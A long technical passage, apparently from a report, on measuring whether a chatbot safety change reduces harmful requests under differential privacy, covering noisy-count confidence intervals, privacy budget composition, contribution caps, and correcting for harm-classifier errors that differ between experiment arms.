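The analyst computes an interval for the logarithm of the relative risk and then converts its ends back into ratios. In the running example at $\varepsilon=1$, the relative risk lies between 0.742 and 0.863, so harmful requests fell by between 14% and 26%. Dividing the ends of the earlier interval by the control rate gave 13% to 27%, which is a little too wide because it doesn't account for errors that partly cancel. If the control count is too high by chance, both the difference and the control rate it is divided by are too high.

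With small counts, the percentage is hardly worth reporting. In the country with 15 and 12 harmful requesters, the confidence interval runs from a 65% fall to an 81% rise. The estimate is also biased upward, because a control count that is too low raises the ratio more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. If the true relative risk were 0.8, the average estimate would be about 0.87, so a 20% fall would look like a 13% fall. Most of this bias comes from sampling rather than from the noise.

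Shoham and Ligett tested their intervals on published medical data. In a trial of aspirin, 104 of 11,037 people who took aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 189 of 11,034 who took a placebo. Noise at $\varepsilon=1$ increased the width of the interval for the relative risk by only 3%, from 0.264 to 0.273. Heart attacks were rare, but there were enough of them for the noise to make little difference.

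In a 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin with only 107 tuberculosis patients, the interval for the relative chance of survival was 0.461 wide without noise and 0.668 at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ its average width was 141. A few of the 100,000 simulated releases probably account for nearly all of that average. Shoham and Ligett replace any noisy count below 1 with 1, and when this happens to the control group's count, the interval becomes millions wide. The typical interval was much narrower than the average, but an analyst with a single release could still get one of the very wide ones.

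The published interval widths fit twice the stated amount of noise, so they probably correspond to half the $\varepsilon$ shown. If so, the method performs better at each privacy level than the paper reports.

### Intervals and tests for small counts

Noise can make a small count negative. If an arm in a small country has a published count of −1 at $\varepsilon=1$, replacing it with zero and applying the usual formula gives an interval from −2.8 to 2.8 people, and the negative half of that interval is impossible.

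Kao and Reiter compared five ways to compute a confidence interval for a single noisy rate. Two adapt standard formulas, two use Bayesian statistics, and one simulates the whole process for many possible true rates and keeps the rates that could plausibly have produced the published figure. They tested each method on simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 people, with true rates from 10% to 80% and $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 5, repeating every simulation 5,000 times.

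With 1,000 people, all five methods worked well. With 100 people, the standard formulas often gave impossible values. At a true rate of 10% and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 90% of the intervals from the simplest formula extended below 0 or above 1. Kao and Reiter preferred the Bayesian intervals, which contained the true rate about as often as intended and were sometimes narrower. In the same case, the Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand had an average width of 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the simplest formula.

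The Bayesian method weights every true count the arm could have had by how likely the noise was to turn it into the published figure, then calculates which underlying rates could have produced those counts. For the published count of −1, it gives a range of 0.04 to 5.8 for the arm's expected number of harmful requesters, which includes no impossible values.

None of the simulations used a rate below 10%. This matters little for the running example, because the accuracy of the normal approximation behind the simple formula depends mainly on how many people have the trait. The control arm has 1,500 such people, while Kao and Reiter's samples of 1,000 had only 100 at the lowest rate.

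Fisher's exact test also works for small counts. It assumes that the safety change altered nobody's outcome, which is called the sharp null hypothesis. In the running example, this means that the same 2,700 people would have made harmful requests in either arm, and chance alone put 1,200 of them in the treatment arm. The p-value is the probability that chance would put 1,200 or fewer there, which is about four in a billion.

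Publishing that probability could reveal something about an individual, so it needs protection too. Sun and Reiter (2026) explain in *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* that adding noise to it directly works badly, because changing one person's outcome can, in the worst case, move the p-value by at least a half on a scale from 0 to 1. They instead add noise to the two counts, work out how likely each possible pair of true counts is, and calculate the p-value for every pair. This gives the analyst a range of plausible p-values.

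Sun and Reiter's method also lets the analyst leave the result undecided. In their main simulations, the method gives a verdict only if there is at least a 97.5% probability that it matches the verdict from the exact counts. Otherwise the analyst can stop, or use more of the privacy budget for a second noisy release and combine it with the first. A separate version keeps the false-positive rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, for analysts who care more about limiting false positives than about matching the exact test.

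They tried the method on ADAPTABLE, a trial that compared two daily doses of aspirin in about 15,000 heart patients. Of those on the higher dose, 569 died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke, compared with 590 on the lower dose. The exact p-value was 0.746, which gives no reason to think the dose mattered. The private test led to the same conclusion at $\varepsilon$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. It was inconclusive at $\varepsilon=0.06$, but a second release at $\varepsilon=0.07$ gave a conclusive result.

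In simulations with only 100 people in an experiment and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the plausible p-values covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The method quantifies this uncertainty but cannot remove it.

Sun and Reiter showed that replacing negative counts with zero before publication makes no difference to their Bayesian results when the noise is a whole-number version of Laplace noise, although Kao and Reiter expected it to widen the intervals. But if someone added up the replaced counts from many small countries, the errors would no longer cancel, so it is safer to publish the negative numbers.

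### Checking the results every day

Product teams usually look at an experiment's results before it ends. If they stop as soon as an ordinary 95% interval excludes zero, each extra check raises the chance of a false result. With ten evenly spaced checks, a safety change that has no effect would appear to reduce or increase harmful requests about 19% of the time.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\ldots$, one after each new participant, built so that the chance of any of them ever missing the true effect is at most 5%:

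$$\Pr(\Delta\notin C_t\text{ for some }t\ge1)\le0.05.$$

A confidence sequence keeps its stated coverage even if the team checks the results whenever it likes and stops for any reason. An ordinary confidence interval guarantees that coverage only for one sample size chosen in advance.

To use a confidence sequence, the chatbot provider could enrol users in stages so that a new group finishes its week every day. Each user would still report only once. With noisy totals, each group's total would have its own noise, which would matter little as long as each group contained enough harmful requesters. Publishing new totals for the same people every day would use more of the privacy budget.

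Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed confidence sequences for locally private reports, including a version for randomised experiments that hides each person's arm as well as their outcome. Their method also works if the effect changes over time, as it might when users discover a way around a new safeguard. In that case, it tracks the average effect among everyone who has taken part so far. In one simulated example at $\varepsilon=2$, the treatment was harmful at first but later became beneficial. The average effect became positive after 618 participants, and the method detected this after 1,654.

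This version is far too imprecise for rare harms. With the running example's two million users and $\varepsilon=1$, the margin would be 0.93 percentage points, about 30 times the effect. An ordinary interval from the same reports, valid for a single look, would have a margin of 0.60 points, so allowing repeated checks widens the interval by about 55%. Even without privacy noise, the confidence sequence's margin would be 0.43 points, because the method allows for the largest variance that an outcome between 0 and 1 can have. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also offer versions that adapt to the actual variance, but these can't remove the noise that local privacy adds.

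Repeated checks are much more practical with noisy totals. If the provider applied the same mathematics to them, using their actual variance and treating the errors as normal, the margin after all two million users would be about 0.016 percentage points instead of 0.010, still only about half the 0.030-point fall. With a fall that large, the interval would typically exclude zero once each arm had about 300,000 users, so the provider could stop the experiment at less than a third of its planned size.

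## How quickly do repeated measurements use up the privacy budget?

The experiments described so far end with one noisy count for each arm. A provider will usually also want to know whether the effect lasts beyond the first week, whether it holds for weapons as well as fraud, and whether the next safety change works better. Each answer reveals a little more about the same people. The privacy budget is the largest total ε allowed across all releases about those people. It is only meaningful if the provider also states how much of a person's data it covers.

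### The privacy unit

The privacy unit is the part of the data that the guarantee hides as a whole. In the definition of differential privacy, it is whatever may differ between the data sets $D$ and $D'$. Under *event-level privacy*, as described in NIST's glossary, the unit is a single event, such as one transaction. For a chatbot, the event could be one conversation. Urania, a research system for summarising chatbot use, protects this unit. The provider could also choose a larger unit, such as everything a user wrote in a week or has ever written.

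The same ε gives a person much weaker protection when it applies to each chat rather than to all of their chats together. Suppose someone asks for help with a phishing scam in five separate chats. If ε is 1 for each chat, an observer's odds about any single chat can grow by a factor of at most 2.72, but the odds that this person was planning a scam can grow by a factor of up to 148, because all five chats are evidence of it.

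Google's Recorder system shows how easily a per-upload guarantee can be confused with a per-user one. Lagzdin and Ramage report a "user-level ε = 1", which matches the per-upload guarantee in the paper by Cheu and colleagues only if each phone contributes a single upload. With five uploads, the guarantee for the phone's owner would weaken to ε = 5, and with one upload a week for 12 weeks, it would weaken to ε = 12.

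Google plans to add a feature that combines a user's uploads inside the TEE. Until it is ready, a team that wants to protect a user's whole week must be careful about when devices upload. With the feature, the access policy would include the unit of privacy protection, so outsiders could check it. Phones can't always save up a week of data before uploading, because some apps may have to delete it after two days.

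Privacy budgets that cover different lengths of time are also hard to compare. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, kept by a privacy consultant, compares a system with ε = 0.2 for each user's day to one with ε = 3 for each user's month. The daily system protects any single day better, but its losses can add up to 6 over 30 days, so the monthly system protects the whole month better. Experts also get confused about what a budget covers. When Google shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66, the resulting paper did not spell out that this covered one user's trips between two particular areas in one week. Other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake this for protection of everything about a user, and the paper's authors published a clarification.

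### Why the losses add up

Suppose the provider publishes one result with $\varepsilon_1$ and another with $\varepsilon_2$ about the same people, using fresh noise each time. The two noises are independent, so the probability of seeing both results is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one person's data can multiply the first probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, which gives

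$$\frac{\Pr[\text{both results}\mid D]}{\Pr[\text{both results}\mid D']}\le e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}.$$

This rule is called sequential composition, and the δ values add up in the same way. It doesn't apply across the two arms of an experiment, because each user is in only one arm. The overall ε is then the larger of the two arms' values rather than their sum (parallel composition).

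### Twelve weeks and ten kinds of harm

If the provider wants a weekly figure for each of ten categories of harm, such as weapons, fraud and malware, it will make 120 releases over 12 weeks, each with one count per arm. A persistent misuser could appear in all 120, so the releases share one privacy budget. If the provider splits a total of ε = 1 equally, each release gets ε = 1/120.

Laplace noise then needs a scale of 120, which has a variance of 28,800 in each arm. To keep the comparison simple, let every category be as common as harmful requests in the running example, with 1,500 harmful requesters in the control arm and 1,200 in the treatment arm. The sampling variance of the difference is 2,696, as before, and the 95% confidence interval becomes

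$$0.030\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{2{,}696+28{,}800+28{,}800}}{1{,}000{,}000}\times100\approx0.030\pm0.048\text{ percentage points.}$$

The margin was 0.010 with a single release at ε = 1. It is now larger than the effect, and the chance of detecting the fall in any given week and category has dropped from above 99.9% to about 23%.

Real categories would be smaller. If the 1,500 harmful requesters were split evenly among the ten categories, each category would fall from 150 people to 120, a difference of 30 with a margin of error of about 470. Even exact counts would have a margin of 32, which is larger than the difference, so a million users per arm are too few to detect this drop in a single category, with or without privacy noise.

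The provider has several ways to get more precise figures from the same users, listed here for the larger categories.

| Plan | 95% margin, in percentage points | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 120 releases, Laplace noise, total ε = 1 | 0.048 | Most of the precision |
| 120 releases, Gaussian noise, total ε = 1 | 0.020 | A guarantee without δ |
| Ten categories, final week only, total ε = 1 | 0.011 | The weekly trend |
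| Ten categories every week, ε = 1 renewed weekly | 0.011 | Strong protection for anything longer than a week |

Gaussian noise helps because simple addition allows for the worst case, in which every release gives the strongest possible evidence against a person. In practice, the noise makes some releases count against the person and others in their favor, so the total evidence tends to grow with the square root of the number of releases. The guarantee needs a small δ to cover the unlucky cases in which most of the evidence points the same way. For $k$ releases with a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a billion, the noise in each count needs a standard deviation of about $5.5\sqrt{k}$, compared with $1.41k$ for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is therefore better only above about 15 releases.

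Asking fewer questions keeps the stronger guarantee but requires planning. If the provider publishes all 120 noisy figures and then averages a category's 12 weeks, much of the noise cancels and the margin falls to between 0.014 and 0.017, depending on the extent to which the same people misuse the chatbot every week. If it instead asks only for each category's 12-week average, the margin is between 0.005 and 0.011.

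Renewing the budget every week changes the privacy unit from a user to a user's week. After 12 weeks, the guarantee for a user's whole record weakens to ε = 12. An observer who initially thought there was a 0.15% chance that a particular person had misused the chatbot throughout could in theory become 99.6% sure of it. The risk is greatest for people who make harmful requests week after week, who are also the people a safety team most wants to measure.

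### Spending the budget where it helps most

Splitting the budget equally is rarely the best choice. Suppose the provider cares most about one category's figure for the final week. Giving that figure a tenth of the budget cuts its margin from 0.048 points to 0.011, close to the 0.010 it would have without any noise. The other 119 figures share the remaining nine-tenths, and their margin grows only from 0.048 to 0.053.

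A company that runs many experiments faces the same choice on a larger scale. *DPolicy* (2025) proposes using the composition rules to manage privacy risk across all of an organisation's releases. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) divides one budget among many experiments by giving each additional small amount of budget to whichever experiment would gain most from it, until the gains are equal. If the budget is very small, the best plan can be to spend all of it on one experiment.

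They simulated this with statistics from 78 experiments, averaging 21 million visitors each, by the fashion retailer ASOS. Their method often produced substantially more clicks than equal shares did. The advantage was largest for total budgets of about 5 to 20. With tiny budgets, neither method yielded much information, and with huge ones, both came close to the best possible result.

The size of those gains doesn't carry over to chatbots, because Ponte and Ferecatu's experiments protect what a retailer's choice of items reveals about a visitor and leave the visitor's clicks visible. An outside tracker might infer the visitor's interests from the items shown, so the retailer sometimes shows a random one. Ponte and Ferecatu's warning about overlapping experiments does apply to chatbots. A customer's total privacy loss is at most the sum of the losses from the experiments that person takes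 part in, so a company-wide budget has to allow for someone who takes part in all of them.

Splitting the privacy budget across experiments that include every user gives more precise results than avoiding that sum by putting each user in only one experiment. Suppose a chatbot provider has ten safety changes to test on two million users. With separate groups, each experiment has 100,000 users per arm and can use the full ε = 1, but its margin is 0.032 points, too wide to detect the fall of 0.030. If every user takes part in all ten experiments at ε = 0.1 each, the total is still 1 and the margin is 0.011. Both plans need the same amount of noise relative to the number of users, but separate groups have ten times the sampling variance. With shared users, the provider would have to randomise each change independently, and each result would describe how the change works alongside the other nine.

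### Enforcing the limit

Unless something enforces the privacy budget, users have to trust the provider not to exceed it. Google's system enforces it through the key management service's record of used uploads. This record can be short, such as a date before which all data has no budget left. Several analyses can run on the same uploads at the same time, but each result stays encrypted until the service has recorded the use, so the provider can't run a query repeatedly and keep the answer it likes best.

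The record tracks privacy budget use per upload rather than per person, so next week's upload from the same phone starts with a new budget. Until Google's system can regroup uploads by user, any limit on the total budget a person uses over 12 weeks depends on the upload schedule.

Safety teams also tend to choose their next question after seeing the last answer. A privacy filter is software that tracks the releases made this way and blocks any that would exceed the budget. More exact accounting lets a filter allow more releases without weakening the guarantee. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) compares two filters for a budget defined in terms of Gaussian noise. For each release, the simpler filter deducts over 50% more from the square of the budget than the more exact one. The more exact filter eventually allows about 57% more releases, as many as if the analyst had fixed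 all the questions in advance.

The way a system handles an exhausted budget can bias the experiment. *Big Bird* (2025) is a design for web browsers that lets sites measure advertising under several limits at once, including one for each site and one for all sites together. If any limit can't cover a report, the system replaces the report's contents with zero and deducts nothing from the other limits. In the chatbot experiment, a device with no budget left would therefore be counted as one whose user made no harmful request. If a fifth of the devices in each arm had run out, the provider would expect counts of 1,200 and 960 instead of 1,500 and 1,200, and a fall of 240 instead of 300. If a fifth had run out in the treatment arm only, perhaps because the provider had measured it more often, the apparent fall would be 540. Devices should therefore report that they have no budget left, and the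 provider should leave them out of the rate.

### Caps and heavy misusers

With a yes-or-no outcome, each person adds at most 1 to the total. A provider that counts harmful requests rather than people has to choose a cap on each person's contribution, called a contribution bound, and the noise grows in proportion to it. At ε = 1, a cap of three requests per user needs Laplace noise of scale 3, and a cap of 400 needs scale 400. Cheu and colleagues note that setting the cap too low biases the total and setting it too high adds needless noise.

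Choosing a cap is unusually hard when measuring misuse because a few people may account for most of it. Suppose 1,425 of the 1,500 harmful requesters in the control arm make one, two or three harmful requests in a week, in equal numbers, while the other 75 make 400 each. Those 75 people make 30,000 of the 32,850 requests, or 91%. If the safety change halves their requests and affects nobody else, harmful requests fall by 15,000, or 46%. But with a cap of three, each of the 75 counts for three requests whether they made 400 or 200. The expected total is therefore 3,075 in both arms, and the safety change appears to have had no effect.

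Google's software would set this same cap by default. When an analyst doesn't set a bound, it uses an estimate of the 83rd percentile of the contributions. Google chose this percentile because estimating it took relatively little data, a reason unrelated to misuse. In the example, the 83rd percentile is three among harmful requesters, but it would be zero if the calculation included all users, because 99.85% of them made no harmful request. A bound like this works well for measuring what most people record on their phones, where a few extreme users would only add noise, but in a safety experiment those users may account for the whole effect.

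The choice of cap can leak information. An attacker could mix Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, arranged so that her contribution falls on the 83rd percentile and sets the cap. To prevent this, Google adds noise to the percentile too. It estimates the cap from a random fraction of the uploads and counts only the others, so choosing the cap doesn't increase the total ε.

An analyst can override the automatic cap. With a cap of 400 and a single release at ε = 1, the provider would measure a fall of 15,000 requests with a margin of about 7,800. Without the privacy noise, the margin would still be 7,600, because the number of heavy misusers in each arm varies by chance. A high cap is therefore practical in a large experiment with only one measurement. At ε = 0.1, the margin grows to about 17,400 and the result is no longer significant.

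Another option is to count the people who made at least 300 harmful requests, which is again a yes-or-no outcome for each person. In the example, this number would fall from 75 to zero, with a margin of about 17 at ε = 1. But the provider has to guess a useful threshold in advance, and a threshold of 100 would have missed the change. The extra count also uses part of the privacy budget.

Caps can also limit how many categories a person counts towards. If each user counted only in their most serious category each week, the 120 releases with Laplace noise would have a margin of about 0.014 points instead of 0.048. But someone who stopped asking about weapons and continued to ask about fraud would move from the weapons category to the fraud category, so the safety change would appear to increase fraud requests.

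### Repeated reports from the same device

Local privacy has the same problem more directly, because the provider can see every report and link those from one device. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017) describe in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* how Microsoft handled this when collecting app-use statistics in Windows. They warn that if a device sends $T$ reports with fresh noise, the guarantee weakens to $e^{T\varepsilon}$.

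If a user makes harmful requests in all 12 weeks, at ε = 1 their device reports a 1 about 73% of the time, or in roughly nine weeks. The device of a user who makes none would typically report three 1s. Seeing nine 1s and three 0s multiplies an observer's odds that the user made harmful requests every week rather than never by $e^{9-3}$, about 403, which raises an estimated probability of 0.15% to 38%.

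One remedy is memoization, which earlier researchers proposed and Ding and colleagues adapted. The device generates one noisy answer for each possible true value, stores it, and reports it whenever that value comes up. If a user's behaviour stays the same, the provider learns nothing more from repeated reports. For numbers that change slightly every day, such as seconds of app use, Microsoft's software first rounds the value coarsely, using a different random rounding point on each device. Small changes then usually produce the same stored answer, and the average stays correct.

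Memoization protects steady behaviour, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that if a device's answer changes, the data collector knows for certain that the true value changed. This is tolerable for app use but not for harmful requests. At ε = 1, a device has different stored answers for 0 and 1 about 61% of the time. If such a device sends the same digit for 11 weeks and the other digit once, its user must have made a harmful request in at least one of those 12 weeks. Since most people make none, it was probably the odd week.

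Their formal guarantee has the same gap, because it hides a user only among others with the same pattern of changes. In data on three million people's use of two apps over 31 days, more than two million people had a single constant pattern for each app, while between 1% and 5% had patterns shared with at most one other person. In a chatbot experiment, nearly everyone would have a constant pattern of no harmful requests, and the people who needed protection would be those who did make harmful requests.

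Microsoft therefore added a second layer of noise, flipping each stored answer with probability 0.2 before sending it. This makes it harder to tell when a change happened, though a long-lasting change still shows up over many reports. Microsoft's devices reported every six hours. The paper gives an ε of 0.686 for one app in one round and 1.672 for all of a person's apps together. For the single-app figure, however, its formula yields 0.57 with these settings. In the chatbot experiment, the second layer would widen the local margin from 0.27 percentage points to 0.48.

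### The budgets that companies publish

Modest published values of ε can add up to a large privacy loss when the same people contribute repeatedly. The table uses figures from Ted's list. Its last column adds up the losses for someone who contributes in every period for 12 weeks, or three months for LinkedIn. These sums are upper limits because they ignore tighter accounting and, for Microsoft, memoization.

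| System | Published ε | What it covers | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mobility statistics for cities (Environmental Insights Explorer) | 2 | One user's week | 24 |
| Wikimedia's page-view statistics | 0.72 | One user's day | 60 |
| LinkedIn's audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | One user's month, for each analyst | 105 |
| Apple's emoji suggestions (local privacy) | 4 | One user's day | 336 |
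| Microsoft's app-use statistics (local privacy) | 1.672 | Six hours of one user's data | 562 |

Sums this large guarantee almost nothing about a person's long-term behaviour. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Ted says that even values above 5 "don't look great" when judged by how much an attacker could learn. Companies often add other safeguards. LinkedIn, for instance, returns the same noisy answer if an analyst repeats a query on the same day, so the analyst can't average the noise away.

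Some companies set a budget for a longer period or a whole project. According to Ted, a Microsoft blog post suggests that the company's standard for privately trained models is ε = 4 for each user's data over six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2026) describes a Microsoft study that used data from Windows computers to estimate digital literacy by postal area. The study used a total of ε = 4.1, including 1.0 to decide how to weight different apps and 3.0 for the area statistics. An earlier Microsoft release on broadband coverage used only ε = 0.2.

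No law or standard specified which value of ε Microsoft should use. For the broadband project, its researchers first tried different values on artificial data sets. A chatbot provider could do the same with invented counts before collecting any real reports, to learn how many weekly figures its budget could support. According to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, calls the decision to use it a matter of policy rather than technology, yet general audiences always ask her first how to choose ε.

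*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values of ε span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. Harvard researchers have since launched a public registry of deployments, for which organisations including Apple and Microsoft have described their own systems. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) stresses that ε alone does not describe a guarantee. For a safety experiment, users would also need to know the privacy unit, how many releases the provider plans and when, if ever, the budget resets.

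## What could make the measured fall misleading?

A confidence interval accounts for chance and, if the analyst computes it properly, for privacy noise, but not for systematic errors. If the harm classifier mislabels people, or the safety change drives misuse somewhere the provider can't see, even a narrow interval can miss the true effect. Adding more users doesn't reduce these errors.

### A classifier that makes mistakes

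Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the users who make harmful requests (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Its specificity, the share of harmless users it correctly leaves unflagged, is then 99.9%. In the running example, the provider would expect these counts before adding noise:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requesters flagged | 1,350 | 1,080 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 999 | 999 |
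| All flagged users | 2,349 | 2,079 |
| Measured rate | 0.235% | 0.208% |

The true fall is 20%, but the measured fall is only 11.5%. In percentage points, the measured fall is much closer to the truth, at 0.027 instead of 0.030, because the false flags in the two arms cancel when the provider subtracts one rate from the other. The false flags remain in the control rate, which the provider divides by to get the percentage fall.

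A false-flag rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve because it applies to a person's whole week. Someone who has 20 conversations a week gives the classifier 20 chances to make a mistake. If those mistakes are independent, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 harmless conversations to stay at 0.1%.

Researchers usually study much higher error rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when a chatbot's output becomes unsafe. The strictest false-alarm target was 5%. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless users and caught 80% of harmful requesters, each arm would have about 50,000 false flags. The expected fall would be about 225 people, with a margin of error of about 610.

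### Correcting the count

Rogan and Gladen worked out the standard correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let $p^*$ be the share of users the classifier flags, $p$ the true harmful-request rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come from harmful requesters the classifier catches and harmless users it wrongly flags, so

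$$p^*=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat p=\frac{p^*+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

For the control arm, the corrected rate is (0.00235 − 0.001)/0.899, or 0.15%, which matches the true rate. The algebra is the same as for randomised response, but the provider doesn't set the classifier's error rates and has to estimate them from people whose true label it knows.

If the error rates are the same in both arms, the specificity term in the numerator cancels, and the corrected fall is the measured fall divided by $Se+Sp-1$. In the example, 0.0270/0.899 recovers the true 0.030 points. The margin of error grows from 0.010 to 0.0145 points even if the provider knows both error rates exactly, because the number of false flags also varies by chance. The provider would need about twice as many users to restore the original precision.

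The interval also has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance for an AI judge that labels $n$ items, checked against $m_1$ labelled examples of one kind and $m_0$ of the other. For one arm of the experiment, these are labelled harmful and harmless users:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

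Privacy noise adds $v/n^2$ to the numerator, where $v$ is the variance of the noise in the arm's count.

Suppose the provider has labels for 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless users. The corrected control rate is then 0.15%, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points, and about 97% of its variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. If both arms share the same error rates, the fall is 0.030 points, plus or minus about 0.015. But because the control rate is so uncertain, the fall could be anywhere from 14% to 38% of that rate, even before allowing for uncertainty in the fall itself.

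Lee and colleagues point out that once the experiment is very large, the width of the interval for a rate depends only on the labelled sample, so they choose how many examples of each kind to label. By the same reasoning, the provider should label about 70 harmless users for every harmful one, because a small error in the specificity affects nearly everyone in the experiment.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small labelled sample can make a corrected rate imprecise. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate remains very uncertain.

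Corrected rates can also be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. Where only three labels were available to estimate specificity, three of four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the correction cannot recover a rate from a count of zero.

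Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertain error rates but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues adjust their interval by adding a few imaginary observations to each count, which helps when the real counts are small.

### Errors that differ between the arms

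A classifier that is very accurate overall can still give a false result if its errors differ between the arms. In the next table, the control arm always has 1,500 harmful requesters and 2,349 flagged users.

| Treatment arm | Harmful requesters | Flagged users | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as control | 1,200 | 2,079 | 11.5% fall |
| False flags rise to 0.13% | 1,200 | 2,378 | 1.3% rise |
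| False flags drop to 0.07% | 1,200 | 1,779 | 24% fall |
| False flags drop to 0.07% | 1,500 | 2,049 | 13% fall |
| Sensitivity drops to 72% | 1,500 | 2,079 | 11.5% fall |

A shift of 0.03 points in the false-flag rate is as large as the true effect, so it can hide a real improvement or make one appear where there was none. The first and last rows look the same in the provider's data, even though the safety change had no effect in the last.

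Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for this distortion. Each arm's bias is its false-flag share minus its missed share,

$$b=(1-Sp)(1-p)-(1-Se)p,$$

and the measured difference between treatment and control is wrong by $b_t-b_c$. Only the difference between the biases matters, so a single accuracy score for both arms together doesn't show whether the comparison is sound.

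Crayton tested this by asking six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then using follow-up prompts to pressure them in different ways. An automatic scorer labelled unsupported claims. The scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 (a measure that combines false flags and misses, where 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

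A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. The scorer measured a 9.3-point rise in unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral prompt. A separate language model, used as the reference, measured a rise of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For two other comparisons, the direction of the effect was the same with the scorer and the reference.

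A safety change can cause the same problem if the classifier reads the chatbot's answers as well as the user's requests. Suppose a nursing student asks about lethal doses and the retrained model refuses. The refusal might make the classifier more likely to label the question harmful, which would add false flags in the treatment arm and hide part of the fall. If the new model responds to harmful questions with reassuring safety advice, the classifier might miss more of them, which would exaggerate the fall.

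The provider can reduce this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and using the same frozen version in both arms. If the safety change is a new filter, the provider shouldn't also use that filter to count harmful requests, because it would then measure the two arms differently. Even with these precautions, the chatbot's replies can affect the count by changing what users write next. To count harmful answers, the provider has to show the classifier the replies.

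Even a classifier with the same error rate for every message can produce more false flags in one arm than the other. If the safety change makes people send 10% fewer messages, the treatment arm gets about 100 fewer false flags. That exaggerates the fall by 0.010 points, a third of the true effect. The provider can check for this by comparing the number of messages in each arm, without reading them.

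The provider could correct each arm with its own error rates, but with 10,000 labelled harmless users and 200 labelled harmful ones in each arm, the margin of error for the corrected fall would be about 0.10 points, more than three times the effect. The same problem arose in Crayton, where correcting each prompt separately gave a rise of 3.2 points for one comparison, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

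Using one set of error rates for both arms avoids this imprecision but can reverse the result if the rates differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used AI judges to compare two models' answers to test questions. Youden's J ($Se+Sp-1$) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. For these questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates showed with confidence that one model was worse when it was actually better.

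Fiedler recommends checking J, and how much it differs between the things being compared, before trusting a correction. When harm is rare, this check needs a very large sample. Although J is high in the chatbot example, at 0.899, a difference in J of 0.0003 between the arms is enough to erase the effect. Crayton calculated that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% with 80% power takes about 292 labelled negative cases per arm. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.13% with the same power would take about 200,000 per arm.

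### Checking the classifier without reading private chats

The provider needs true labels to estimate these error rates, but it has promised not to read people's conversations. It could ask some users for permission. This works best for measuring false flags, because ordinary users are the easiest to recruit. People who make harmful requests are less likely to agree, and those who do may be careless or just curious. The classifier would probably catch them more easily than determined misusers, so the provider would overestimate the classifier's sensitivity and correct the harmful-request rate too little.

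A random sample would also need about 133,000 users to include 200 harmful requesters at a rate of 0.15%, even if those requesters consented as often as everyone else. Reviewers could save time by reading only flagged chats, but they would never see the requests the classifier missed. Sampling deliberately difficult cases can also give a misleading estimate of accuracy. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags under neutral prompts were correct in a sample full of difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

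Reviewers should not see the classifier's verdict before they decide. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which made people more likely to agree with it.

The provider can write or generate chats with known labels and run the classifier on them, which avoids the need for consent. It can also send the same opening requests to the old and new versions of the chatbot and check whether the classifier labels the resulting chats differently. This comparison is a good way to find classifier errors that differ between the two versions.

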